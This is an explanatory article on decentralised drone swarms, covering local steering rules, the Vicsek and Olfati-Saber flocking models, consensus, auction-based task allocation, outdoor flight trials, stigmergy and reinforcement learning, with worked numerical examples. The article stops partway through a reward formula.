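# Drone swarms without central command: coordination, the spread of faults and emergent behaviour

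## What is a drone swarm without central command?

A drone is an aircraft with no person on board. In a decentralised swarm, each drone computes its own actions from what it senses and from the messages of drones nearby. No ground computer, lead aircraft or pilot steers the drones individually, but people still choose the task, launch the aircraft and are responsible for what happens. Engineers took the idea largely from animals. Guy Theraulaz and Gautier Hattenberger point out in *The evolving world of drones* (Europhysics News, 2026) that a fish reacts to the animals close to it without a picture of the whole school, and a bird does so without following a leader's detailed plan.

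Everyday use of the word "swarm" is much looser. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) includes groups on pre-programmed flight paths, and Built In's *What Is a Drone Swarm?* gives a light show over Shenzhen as its record example. Light-show drones are a scripted fleet, in which each drone flies a pre-programmed path and does not react to the others. Journalists also saw "swarms" over Nagorno-Karabakh, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, those drones were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. A headline about thousands of drones most likely describes a scripted fleet.

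Some writers, such as Bates and Quick (2025) in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, go further and deny that real swarms exist. Bates and Quick reserve the word for groups that keep one synchronised picture of the situation and decide jointly what to do next, and they found none. (Bates runs a company that licenses software for this purpose.) Decentralised swarms have flown, however, if the test is simply whether each drone computes its own movements. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, had 100 drones coordinate their own traffic within a circle of 125 metres' radius.

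In 2026 such swarms fly mostly in research and trials. Dorigo and Heinrich (2026), in *When drones learn from each other*, name inspection, environmental monitoring, agriculture and emergency response as the likely uses, and describe the move out of the laboratory as slow. Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, reports eight weeks of army experiments with eight drones, and Ukrainian firms have small systems in combat. There is little commercial demand. In *Drone swarms*, Gábor Vásárhelyi (2026) recounts helping to found a company in 2015 to build on his group's research into decentralised swarms. The company found no customers and turned to light shows. The research itself relies heavily on simulation. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers on multi-robot systems from four conferences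 and found that 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% flew more than three drones.

### Who decides what, and how often

Flying drones with one pilot each takes a lot of labour, because a person makes every decision from take-off to landing. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, The Straits Times' reprint of an Economist article, reports that even a very small military drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path.

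People make nearly all the decisions for a scripted fleet in the days before the flight. Designers fix every path, and a ground station then sends each drone its own program by radio, as Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* describes. During the show, the pilots watch the flight paths and the weather and can call the show off, but nobody decides where each drone should go next.

A central planner repeatedly collects the positions of the whole fleet, computes the next action for each drone and transmits the commands. Its radio and processor limit how fast it can repeat this cycle. One centrally planned system, Crazyswarm, has flown up to 49 quadcopters of less than 50 grams each in dense formation, according to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026).

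In a leader-follower group, one aircraft carries the route, which may come from a pilot or a computer. The followers only compute repeated corrections to their distance and direction from the leader. The leader is the obvious weakness because no other aircraft carries the route. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) treats designs that let the group elect a new leader in flight as a compromise between central and decentralised control.

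In a decentralised swarm, no drone directs the others. Each drone runs the same kind of calculation, typically at least once a second, and the group's movement results from all of these separate calculations. The drones may also divide up tasks by voting or bidding, or they may only react to each other's positions. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists both as forms of coordination without a central controller.

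Humans can closely command a swarm even when nobody directs its second-by-second movement. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, separates command (the orders that humans give) from control (how tasks are divided among the machines) and coordination (how the machines carry them out together). In Vásárhelyi's account, the operator gives the drones a search area, something to look for and perhaps a preferred speed, and the drones work out how to do the search. The companies behind a 2026 trial near Delhi divided the work similarly. Their drones needed a human operator's approval to proceed against a target but coordinated the rest themselves, according to Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act*.

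### Why designers remove the central computer

Designers usually do without central command because it depends on a radio link. A planner can direct only the drones it can reach, and a jammer, a hill or a collapsed building can cut off many of them at once. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, a paper on when a robot team should abandon central control, add that in war even a working link is dangerous, because an opponent can detect and locate its transmissions. Outside war, Phillips and colleagues found a centralised approach too unreliable for their swarm because small drones can carry only weak radios.

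Central control also adds delay, because a drone has to report its position and wait for the planner to compute and send back a command. If the drone needs to react to a gust or a tree sooner than that, the command is out of date when it arrives. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* describes delay that rises in proportion to the number of drones under central control, but stays roughly constant when drones exchange messages only with those nearby.

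Workload is another reason to avoid central command. One person cannot steer fifty aircraft, and a central computer has limits too. Zhou and Hunt describe a warehouse planner that routes hundreds of robots. When something blocks an aisle, the number of possible combinations of new paths grows enormously. A central computer is also a single point of failure, meaning one part whose loss stops the whole system. If it crashes or an attacker takes it over, every drone that depends on it is affected.

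A large fleet does not necessarily need decentralised control. According to *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025), control centres suffer severe delays once they handle hundreds or thousands of drones. Vásárhelyi, who has built drone swarms, says that centrally controlled fleets of several thousand already fly with stable radio networks. Both can be right, because his definition of central control includes flights that a ground station prepares in advance. A flight of this kind, such as a light show, needs few new commands after take-off. The central computer becomes a bottleneck when the drones need new commands all the time, as in a search in shifting wind.

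Without central command, a swarm has no planner that sees the whole field. Each drone's choice is what Vásárhelyi calls "locally rational", meaning that it is sensible given what that drone knows but not necessarily good for the group. A central planner can find shorter routes and save battery. It also makes every path known beforehand, so engineers can repeat a test exactly and a regulator can check the result. With a decentralised swarm, they must reason about interactions that differ from flight to flight. Radio traffic adds uncertainty because drones often broadcast without acknowledgement, so the sender cannot tell who received the message.

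A swarm without central command also lacks a single place from which to stop every drone. Scharre counts it as a strength that nobody can cripple or hijack such a swarm all at once. But the same property makes the swarm harder for its owner to stop, because the order has to reach every drone. Phillips and colleagues gave each of their drones a second radio, slow but long-range, reserved for contact with the ground.

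Few designers treat central and distributed control as mutually exclusive. Vásárhelyi would keep central control wherever it works and leave tasks such as last-moment collision avoidance to the drones. Zhou and Hunt propose a team that starts under a central planner and switches to distributed control when central control becomes less efficient. The switch may be limited to the part of the team that has lost contact. Zhou and Hunt set separate thresholds for leaving central control and returning to it, so that the team does not keep switching back and forth.

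### Five drones search a field

Suppose five drones look for a lost walker in a field 200 metres wide. They fly side by side, 40 metres apart, and each camera covers a strip 40 metres wide, so that together they see the full width. Number them 1 to 5 from left to right. The operator has entered the field's boundaries and a speed of 5 metres per second. The rest follows from a loop that Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe for decentralised swarms in general:

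- **Sense.** Each drone reads its satellite receiver and motion sensors and estimates its own position and speed.
- **Share.** It broadcasts these figures by radio.
- **Compute.** Drone 3 compares its position with those of drones 2 and 4, and works out how to stay level with them and midway between them. Drones 1 and 5 hold 20 metres from the edges of the field.
- **Move.** The motors carry out the correction, and the loop starts again.

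The instruction "stay midway between the drones on either side" is a local rule, because it uses only information available to the drone following it. Drones 2 and 4 are drone 3's neighbours because drone 3 uses their positions in its decisions. It ignores drones 1 and 5.

Real hardware slows the loop. In the swarm of Phillips and colleagues, the satellite receivers updated eight times a second. For its safety check, each drone computed a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcast the box, and compared it with the boxes it received. An overlap meant a possible collision and triggered avoiding action. One check took about half a second, most of it spent on the radio, so the drones always acted on slightly old information. At 5 metres per second, a drone covers 2.5 metres in that time.

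Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises as drones follow their rules and interact, and that no single drone's program specifies. The evenly spaced line of five is a simple example. Such behaviour can be hard to predict from the rules. Theraulaz and Hattenberger describe experiments in which each drone aligned with, and moved towards, a few influential neighbours. By changing only the strength of those two tendencies, their team turned a loose cloud into a tight formation flying one way.

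If a gust pushes drone 2 ten metres to the right, drone 3 moves five metres to reach the new midpoint, and drone 4 then moves two and a half. Drone 4 does not use drone 2's position, but drone 2 still affects it through drone 3. The disturbance halves at each step here, but other rules can pass it on at full strength or enlarge it. Coupling is the degree to which one drone's state changes what other drones do, and it is tight when the effect is quick and hard to interrupt.

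The gust did no lasting harm, but a fault may. A fault is a defect in a part or in information, and it can lead to a failure, which is the loss of a wanted function. If drone 2's satellite receiver develops a fault and places the drone ten metres too far to the right, the drone steers left until the reading looks correct. Once the line settles, the five reported positions are perfectly spaced, but the swarm has failed to search a strip ten metres wide between drones 2 and 3. Yao and colleagues note that most defences against false satellite signals ignore errors of up to about ten metres, because ordinary positioning is no more exact than that. A lone drone can usually tolerate an error of this size, but in a swarm other drones steer by the same wrong position.

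Drone 4 then loses its camera but flies on normally. This is a partial failure, in which a drone loses one function but still takes part in the swarm. Drone 4 keeps broadcasting its position and its neighbours keep their distance, but no drone searches its strip. A drone that leaves the swarm altogether can be easier to deal with. In the Delhi trial, one drone had to return because its battery was low, and the others divided its share of the search area among themselves.

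That remedy depends on the other drones working, but strong wind, interference with satellite signals, or an error in their shared software can disable all five drones in the line at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding a sixth drone of the same kind does little to protect against it. Phillips and colleagues used eight identical aircraft, as is common. Using identical drones makes a swarm easier to build, but it also means that they all share any design error.

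## How do drones coordinate by local rules?

The midpoint rule in the five-drone search keeps a line evenly spaced, but it does not help a group turn together, divide around a tree or travel somewhere new. Many flocking methods for drones derive from rules for simulated birds. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) animated a flock by giving every bird the same short program instead of drawing each bird's path by hand.

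### Three steering rules

The program has three rules, which engineers now usually call separation, alignment and cohesion. Reynolds ranked them in that order. Separation steers a bird away from neighbours that are too close. Alignment makes it match its neighbours' speed and direction, and cohesion steers it towards their average position.

Separation and alignment make up for each other's weaknesses. Separation uses only positions, so it takes no account of how fast a neighbour is approaching. Alignment, which uses only velocities, keeps the gap between two birds constant once their velocities match, so Reynolds treats it as a predictive form of collision avoidance. Cohesion has little effect deep inside the flock, where a bird has neighbours on all sides and their average position is close to its own. At the edge, all the neighbours are on one side, so cohesion pulls the bird strongly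 inwards.

The rules work only if each bird responds just to its near neighbours. In an earlier version, every bird steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a scattered flock rushed to a single point. Short-range perception also lets the flock split around an obstacle, because a bird that still has close neighbours does not react when the rest turn away. The flock's motion also depends on how influence fades with distance. When attraction and repulsion varied in proportion to distance, like the force of a spring, the flock bounced. An inverse-square rule, under which a neighbour twice as far away has a quarter of the influence, gave smoother motion.

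Reynolds judged the result largely by eye. His program gave each simulated bird the exact positions of others from the computer's memory, an advantage that no drone has.

### Alignment alone: the Vicsek model

Physicists wanted a flock simple enough to measure. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only alignment and added random error. Their particles all move at the same constant speed, and each repeatedly takes the average direction of the particles around it:

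θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t)Δt

Here θᵢ is the direction of particle i, xᵢ is its position, t counts the time steps and Δt is the length of one step. The velocity vᵢ has constant magnitude v and direction θᵢ. The term ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction of all particles within a distance r of particle i, including i itself. Δθ is a random number between −η/2 and η/2, so η (eta) sets the amount of noise. For a drone, the noise would represent gusts and measurement errors.

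The plain average of compass headings of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which is exactly backwards. The model instead averages the sines and cosines of the headings and takes the angle whose tangent is ⟨sin θ⟩ᵣ/⟨cos θ⟩ᵣ, which gives 0 degrees. Michael Z. Q. points out in *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* that this fails if the neighbours' directions cancel exactly, because the formula then divides zero by zero. One proposed fix is to have the particle keep its old direction. Exact cancellation should be very rare when the headings are random, but near-cancellation is a practical concern, because a small change in one heading can then swing the average a long way.

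To measure how well the group agrees, Vicsek and colleagues add up all N velocities and compare the length of the result with its greatest possible value:

vₐ = |Σᵢ vᵢ| / (Nv)

The measure vₐ is 1 when all particles move the same way and close to 0 when they move at random. The team simulated 300 particles in a square and varied the square's size and the noise. In a large square with errors of up to about 3 degrees, the particles formed separate groups that moved in different directions. In a much smaller square with the same noise, all of them eventually moved in one direction, which no rule had specified. With errors of up to 57 degrees, the motion stayed mostly random, and above a critical noise level the common direction disappears.

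Drones could not fly by this model alone. Its particles are points that can pass through each other, and one that leaves the square on the left re-enters on the right, so the group can never disperse. Drones in open air also need some way to keep a safe distance from each other and stay together as a group.

### A flock that stays together

Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, a report whose journal version appeared in 2006, combined all three of Reynolds's rules in one formula and proved what it does. The formula gives the acceleration uᵢ of drone i:

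uᵢ = Σⱼ φ(sᵢⱼ)nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ) − c₁(qᵢ − g) − c₂(pᵢ − w)

Both sums run over the drone's neighbours j, meaning all drones closer than a range r. The symbols are:

- qᵢ and pᵢ are the position and velocity of drone i.
- sᵢⱼ = (√(1 + δ|qⱼ − qᵢ|²) − 1)/δ is a smoothed measure of the distance between drones i and j, with δ a fixed number between 0 and 1. Ordinary distance has a kink at zero that would spoil the proofs.
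- nᵢⱼ = (qⱼ − qᵢ)/√(1 + δ|qⱼ − qᵢ|²) is an arrow from drone i towards drone j.
- φ is the push or pull between two drones. It is negative (a push) when they are closer than the desired spacing d, positive (a pull) between d and r, and zero beyond r.
- aᵢⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1 that falls smoothly to zero at the range r.
- g and w are the position and velocity of a reference point that represents the group's goal, and c₁ and c₂ are positive numbers that set how strongly the drone follows it.

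The exact form of the push and pull is

φ(s) = ½ρ(s/R)[(a + b)(z + c)/√(1 + (z + c)²) + a − b], with z = s − D

where D and R are the smoothed values of d and r. The numbers a and b limit the strongest pull and the strongest push, with b at least as large as a. The constant c = |a − b|/√(4ab) makes the force zero at the desired spacing, and ρ is a factor that stays at 1 for close neighbours and then falls smoothly to 0 at the range r.

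The first sum covers separation and cohesion, and the second covers alignment. Olfati-Saber found that with these two sums alone, a group of more than about ten drones starting from arbitrary positions most likely breaks into pieces. Drones do not influence each other beyond the range r, so nothing pulls two pieces back together once they are more than r apart.

The last two terms solve the problem because they pull every drone towards the same point from any distance. Olfati-Saber proved that the group then stays within a fixed distance of its own centre and that all the drones' velocities converge. The flock needs no lead aircraft, but every drone must be given the same goal.

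The proof also guarantees that no two drones collide, but only if the group's starting energy, a sum that counts crowding, spread and differences in velocity, is below a threshold. Olfati-Saber capped the push between two drones because real aircraft cannot apply unlimited force, so a fast enough approach can overcome it. The guarantee also assumes that drones know their neighbours' positions exactly and without delay.

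To avoid obstacles, a further version of the formula places an imaginary drone at the nearest point on the obstacle's surface. The real drone keeps its distance from the imaginary one and matches its velocity, so it flies along a wall instead of stopping in front of it. In simulations, flocks using this formula split around obstacles, rejoined and squeezed through gaps.

### Adding up velocities, and which term wins

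Software for real drones often computes a desired velocity and leaves the autopilot to reach it. Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms*, use a particularly simple sum:

v = −(k₁/n) Σⱼ rⱼ/|rⱼ|² + (k₂/n) Σⱼ rⱼ + k₃h/|h|

Here v is the desired velocity, rⱼ is the arrow from the drone to neighbour j, n is the number of neighbours and h is the arrow from the drone to its goal. The first term is separation, which grows as a neighbour gets closer, the second is cohesion, which grows with distance, and the third is a constant pull towards the goal. If the sum exceeds the drone's speed limit, the drone keeps the direction but slows to the limit. Schilling and colleagues left out alignment because their drones used cameras, and a single picture does not show how fast a neighbour is moving.

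The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ determine how a drone moves when the terms conflict. Suppose a drone's only neighbour hovers directly between it and the goal. Let k₁ be 10 and k₂ be 0.1, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. Without a goal, the drone settles 10 metres from its neighbour, where separation and cohesion balance. With the same separation rule, it stops 6.2 metres away if the goal weight is 1, and only 3 metres away if the goal weight is 3. If each drone's position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, a 3-metre gap is no longer safe.

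The drone in this example also never reaches its goal, because the terms cancel and it stays behind its neighbour. Reynolds had found the same problem with obstacles. When two rules produce opposite turns, their weighted average is close to no turn, and the bird flies into the wall. Even when the turns do not cancel, their average can be a bad choice. Between city blocks, north and east may both be clear while north-east leads into a building.

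Reynolds's solution was to allocate the available acceleration to the rules in order of priority until it runs out. Suppose a drone can accelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and separation requires 3, alignment 2 and cohesion 1. Separation gets 3, alignment gets the remaining 1, and cohesion gets nothing until the danger of collision has passed.

Designers of later outdoor swarms mostly kept using weighted sums. Balázs and colleagues, for example, blend planning and last-moment avoidance instead of switching between them. Safety then depends on the weights, which are hard to set by hand. According to Schilling and colleagues, the designers of a thirty-drone flight in 2018 used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good weights. A computer tried many combinations in simulation and bred new ones from the best.

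### Agreeing on a number

Alignment is one case of a more general process. In consensus, drones repeatedly adjust a value towards their neighbours' values until they agree. The value can be a heading, a speed, a meeting point or an estimate of where a target is. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the basic update:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

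Here xᵢ(t) is drone i's value at step t, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε (epsilon) is the step size, which sets how far the drone's value moves towards theirs at each step.

For example, three drones in a line have headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Drone 2 exchanges messages with both of the others, which are out of each other's range. With ε = 1/3, drone 1 turns a third of the way from 0 to 30, to a heading of 10. Drone 3 turns a third of the way from 90 to 30, to a heading of 70. The headings of drone 2's neighbours differ from its own by −30 and +60 degrees, so it turns by a third of the sum, or 10 degrees, to a heading of 40.

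| Update | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 40 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 40 | 40.8 |

The headings approach 40 degrees, the average of the three starting values. The reason is that the links work both ways. Whatever drone 1 gains from its link with drone 2, drone 2 loses through the same link, so the total stays at 120 and an equal share is 40. This depends on every drone following the rule, and a single drone that kept broadcasting a fixed heading would draw the others to it. (Plain averaging is safe here because the headings lie close together. Near north, the drones would need the sines and cosines of the Vicsek model.)

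Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that the process converges under two conditions. The network must be connected, meaning that a chain of links joins every drone to every other. If the link between drones 2 and 3 broke at the start, drones 1 and 2 would agree on 15 degrees and drone 3 would stay at 90. The step size must also be positive and smaller than 1/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any drone has. Here Δ is 2, because drone 2 has two neighbours, so any positive step below 1/2 meets the condition.

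Too large a step makes the drones overshoot. With ε = 1, the three headings go from 0, 30 and 90 to 30, 60 and 30, then 60, 0 and 60, then 0, 120 and 0, with the swings doubling each time. However, the limit of 1/Δ is stricter than necessary for this line of drones, which would still settle with a step of 0.6.

How quickly the drones agree depends on how the network is laid out. After the first update in the example, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a third at each step. In a line of ten drones with the same step size, it eventually shrinks by only about 3% per step, because information has to pass through every drone between the two ends. A few long-distance links can make agreement much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a network of 1,000 members with ten neighbours each, in which randomly redirecting some links raised the quantity that governs the speed of agreement by a factor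 of more than 1,500.

The same update can hold a formation if each drone aims for a set offset from its neighbour instead of the neighbour's position. The midpoint rule from the field search is a consensus update with a step of 1/2. The line spreads out evenly instead of bunching at one point because the two outer drones hold fixed distances from the edges of the field.

### Dividing the work by auction

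Consensus makes drones alike, but a search needs them to do different things. One common method is an auction, in which each drone calculates what a task would cost it and the drone with the lowest bid takes the task. Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, tested an auction of this kind on eight simulated drones that looked for a person in a grid of 64 small sectors. At the start the drones take sectors in turn at a fixed price. After that, drone i bids for any free sector j according to its distance:

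Bᵢⱼ = C(1 + dᵢⱼ/δ)

Bᵢⱼ is the bid, dᵢⱼ is the distance from the drone to the middle of the sector, C is a basic price of 2, and δ here is a scaling distance of 10 metres.

Suppose drone 4 detects that its battery is failing. The system releases all of drone 4's sectors and offers them again. One of them lies 3 metres from drone 3, 5 metres from drone 5 and 9 metres from drone 1. These drones bid 2.6, 3.0 and 3.8 respectively, so drone 3 wins with the lowest bid and adds the sector to its route. Each drone has a limited budget of virtual money, and if drone 3 could not afford 2.6, drone 5 would take the sector. The change of owner doesn't affect the sweep, which still runs in parallel lines.

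Giacomossi and colleagues ran each set-up 100 times. With all eight drones working, the swarm found and confirmed the target in 99% of runs, taking 223 seconds on average. When one drone failed early, the figures were 97% and 307 seconds, and with two failures they were 93% and 382 seconds. Reassigning the work took 13 seconds on average after one failure and 18 after two, with a spread larger than the average. The unsuccessful runs came from drones that got stuck in each other's way, for example while moving into position to confirm a sighting. As in the example of the hovering neighbour, the separation rule kept drones from reaching their goal.

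The simulation was only partly decentralised, because the drones worked out their own bids but one central program compared them and named the winner. In a real swarm, the drones would have to pass bids from neighbour to neighbour until all of them knew the lowest one, and Giacomossi and colleagues expect lost messages to cause delays and contradictory records. Two drones might then search the same sector, or no drone might search it. The auction also starts only when somebody notices the fault, so drone 4 in the earlier field search, which flew on with a dead camera, would have kept its strip.

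Auctions are quick because each drone needs to know only its own distances, but the lowest bid is not always the best choice for the group. For example, suppose two drones must take one sector each. The first is 3 metres from sector A and 4 metres from sector B, while the second is 4 metres from A and 11 metres from B. The first drone wins A with the lowest bid, which leaves B to the second. Together they fly 14 metres, compared with 8 metres if they swapped sectors.

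### From simulation to outdoor flight

Outdoors, drones have to follow such rules using late and inexact information. In 2011, a team led by Sabine Hauert flew ten fixed-wing aircraft by Reynolds's rules, but each kept to its own altitude, so they did not rely on the separation rule to avoid collisions. In *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014), Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues report flights of up to ten quadcopters that could share a single altitude. They describe these as the first stable outdoor flights of a decentralised multi-rotor flock.

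Each drone weighed about a kilogram, measured 80 centimetres across and carried a satellite receiver, a small computer and a radio. It broadcast its position and velocity ten times a second to drones within 50 to 100 metres. Separation worked like a spring that could only push, up to a maximum force. Alignment worked like friction, reducing differences in velocity most strongly between close neighbours. A common target or a soft boundary around the flying area held the group together, much as the shared goal does in Olfati-Saber's formula, without any cohesion between individual drones.

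The drones took about a second and a half to reach a new velocity, and such a delay can make a whole flock swing back and forth. The team therefore made alignment strong and computed each command for about one second ahead. In one test, nine drones followed a tenth twice around a rectangle of 60 by 40 metres. The agreement between their directions averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and dropped briefly at the corners. In another test, nine drones had no leader, only a ring-shaped area to stay in, and they tended to circle it together. The flock flew for up to 20 minutes. At speeds of up to 4 metres per second, it needed 6 to 10 metres between drones, which Vásárhelyi and colleagues considered the minimum safe distance given position errors of 2 metres.

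The same Budapest group flew more drones over the following years. In 2018 it flew a flock of thirty, with imaginary drones along the edges of the flying area to push the real ones back, and in 2020 it flew a flock of 52. In 2023, Balázs and colleagues flew a hundred drones to separate destinations instead of as a flock. Each drone headed for its own point on the edge of the circle and received a new one on arrival, so their paths crossed constantly.

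In that task, matching every neighbour's velocity would pull a drone off its route, so the drones applied alignment mainly to neighbours that threatened a collision. They turned the separation push partly sideways so that two drones meeting head-on would pass each other instead of both backing away. They also broadcast their destinations so that neighbours could predict their movements, and they queued when several were heading for the same spot. The drones flew at 6 metres per second in two layers 14 metres apart. A ground station sent corrections that made their satellite positioning more accurate, but it did not steer them.

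No drones collided. In 400 seconds of records from 97 of the drones, they progressed towards their destinations at an average of 3.6 metres per second, a little over half the travel speed. A few times, two drones came within 3 metres of each other, which the designers counted as risky, and the smallest gap was 1.5 metres. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone who repeats the flight to allow more room. They had simulated up to 5,000 drones with the same method, but the close passes show that good results in simulation do not transfer exactly to real flight. They also mention a 2017 US Air Force video of 100 small fixed-wing drones moving as a group, but do not use it as evidence because it does not explain how the aircraft coordinated.

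The Budapest flights all relied on satellite positions that the drones shared by radio, and tall buildings can disrupt both satellite and radio signals. To avoid relying on shared positions, Schilling and colleagues gave each of nine simulated drones six cameras covering every direction. They trained a neural network to turn the images into the velocity that the separation and cohesion rules would have produced. The simulated drones stayed together and avoided each other without exchanging messages, but each still needed the location of its goal.

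Small indoor swarms remain useful for testing new rules. Quinn, Molloy and Šiljak (2025), in *Decentralised, Self-Organising Drone Swarms using Coupled Oscillators*, flew up to five palm-sized drones that found their positions from infrared base stations in the room. Each drone adjusted an internal clock whenever it received a neighbour's signal, so that the clocks synchronised, much as fireflies come to flash together. Each drone also ran a second clock that shifted away from those of its neighbours, so that the drones transmitted at different times and their messages didn't overlap.

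At first each drone reacted only to the latest message, and the group kept shifting position. When the drones averaged the last ten or twenty messages, they settled into a regular pentagon, though longer averaging made them slower to respond. During one flight a drone failed, and three of the others closed the gap.

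## What do positive feedback and learning add?

Consensus works for headings because a value between two headings is also a heading. It fails when drones have to choose between separate options, such as two landing sites, because the average is a point between the sites, where landing may be impossible. A swarm can make such a choice through positive feedback, in which drones become more likely to choose an option because others have already chosen it.

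In positive feedback, the drones' choices reinforce each other during flight. This has little to do with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in simulation before take-off. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that turns a drone's observations into actions, and the policy normally stays fixed during the flight.

### Marks in a shared map

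An ant that finds food leaves a trail of scent, or pheromone, on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent, which attracts still more ants. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through marks left in a shared environment. Drones can use digital marks instead. Each drone keeps a map, adds entries such as "safe corridor here" with a time and a strength, and passes them to its neighbours. The swarm needs no central map, although the drones' copies differ until the messages get through.

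Dorigo and Heinrich compare such marks with two other ways to share a discovery, using the example of a drone that finds a safe corridor in a collapsed building. The drone can message the others directly, which is effective but may overload the network if many drones transmit at once. The others can also watch it and copy its route, which uses fewer resources, but they have to infer why it went that way. A mark stays useful after the drone has left, but it can mislead the swarm if the corridor has since become blocked.

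A small example shows how marks produce a choice. Ten drones arrive one after another and each picks landing site A or B, which are equally good. Each drone leaves one mark at the site it picks. If a drone finds a marks at site A and b marks at site B, suppose that it picks A with probability

P = (1 + a)² / [(1 + a)² + (1 + b)²]

The first drone finds no marks, so it chooses between the two sites at random. If it picks A, the second drone has an 80% chance of picking A. If the second also picks A, the third has a 90% chance of doing the same. All ten drones end up at the same site in about 60% of cases, compared with 0.2% if each tossed a coin. Because the sites are equal, only the first few random choices determine which one the drones favour.

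This is harmless if the sites are equal, but not if A is too soft to land on, the first drone misjudged it, and the others followed the marks without checking. With ten marks at A, an eleventh drone tries B less than 1% of the time. Removing the squares from the formula weakens the feedback and raises that figure to 8%, but then all ten drones agree in only 18% of cases. Strong feedback therefore helps the drones agree quickly but makes them less likely to try B and discover the mistake.

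Old marks can fade, as pheromone does when it evaporates. If marks lose half their strength every minute and no drone adds new ones, the ten marks at A have a combined strength of only 0.3 after five minutes, and the next drone tries B 37% of the time. However, if passing drones add a mark every 30 seconds, A keeps a strength of about 3.4 and the next drone tries B only 5% of the time. Decay therefore works best if drones mark a site only after checking it themselves. Decay can also be too fast, since with a half-life of ten seconds almost nothing is left of a useful mark after a minute.

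Negative feedback makes a choice less likely. For example, a drone that finds A too soft could post a warning that cancels four marks, so three warnings would cancel all ten. Limiting the number of drones per site has a similar effect, because it sends latecomers elsewhere. However, a drone with a faulty camera could post warnings that cancel the marks at a good site.

Li, Phan and colleagues, in *Informational Memory Shapes Collective Behavior in Intelligent Swarms*, studied such feedback with drones on an air table, a low-friction surface. Each drone held one of two values and updated it from its memory of recent collisions. The whole group could settle on one value or switch chaotically between collective states, depending on the length of the memory and the decision rule. The drones moved in only two dimensions and were not choosing between better and worse sites, but the experiment shows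 that feedback does not always lead to a stable decision.

### Waiting for a quorum

A quorum rule delays commitment until a set number of drones support an option. Suppose five drones inspect a landing site, and each judges it correctly 80% of the time. If they judge independently, the size of the quorum has these effects:

| Approvals needed | Swarm accepts an unsafe site | Swarm accepts a safe site |
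|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

A higher quorum prevents bad landings but makes the swarm reject more good sites, which uses more time and battery. The calculation also depends on the drones judging each site independently. If four drones copy the first one's opinion, the five approvals amount to one judgement, and the swarm accepts an unsafe site 20% of the time whatever the quorum.

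Dorigo and Heinrich therefore recommend that drones keep some independence, share how uncertain their observations are and give less weight to unreliable ones. They argue in general terms, without specific thresholds or decay rates, so designers have to find those for each task.

### How a swarm learns a policy

Designers can also let a computer search for good behaviour. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several simulated drones act together, receive scores and adjust their policies to score higher. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, trained drones to follow a leader without radio contact. Only the leader has the route, and the followers have no information about which drone is the leader.

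In the system Choi and colleagues trained, each follower observes its own velocity and orientation, the relative positions and velocities of up to six neighbours, and a coarse grid of distances to obstacles. All of this comes from onboard sensors, mainly a laser scanner. They left out the drone's position on the map so that the policy could not memorise a particular course. The policy outputs a three-dimensional velocity, which the autopilot carries out.

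After each action, the drone receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Choi and colleagues penalise a follower for being closer than 1.6 metres to a neighbour or more than 2 metres from the centre of the flock. With their weights, a follower loses 0.5 points for being 1.2 metres from a neighbour and 1.5 points for being 3 metres from the centre. It loses 10 points for a collision, which also ends the attempt. Further terms cover obstacles, steady flight and keeping neighbours in view. They do not reward alignment, because a follower that matched the average direction of its neighbours would respond too weakly when the leader turned.

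These are individual rewards, since each follower's score depends largely on its own position. Lai (2026), in *Resilient Topology-Aware Coordination for Dynamic 3D UAV Networks under Node Failure*, uses a team reward for four simulated drones that provide mobile network coverage to 140 people. Every drone receives the same score:

r = 3.5C + 0.5F + 0.5M + 0.1E − 0.1H

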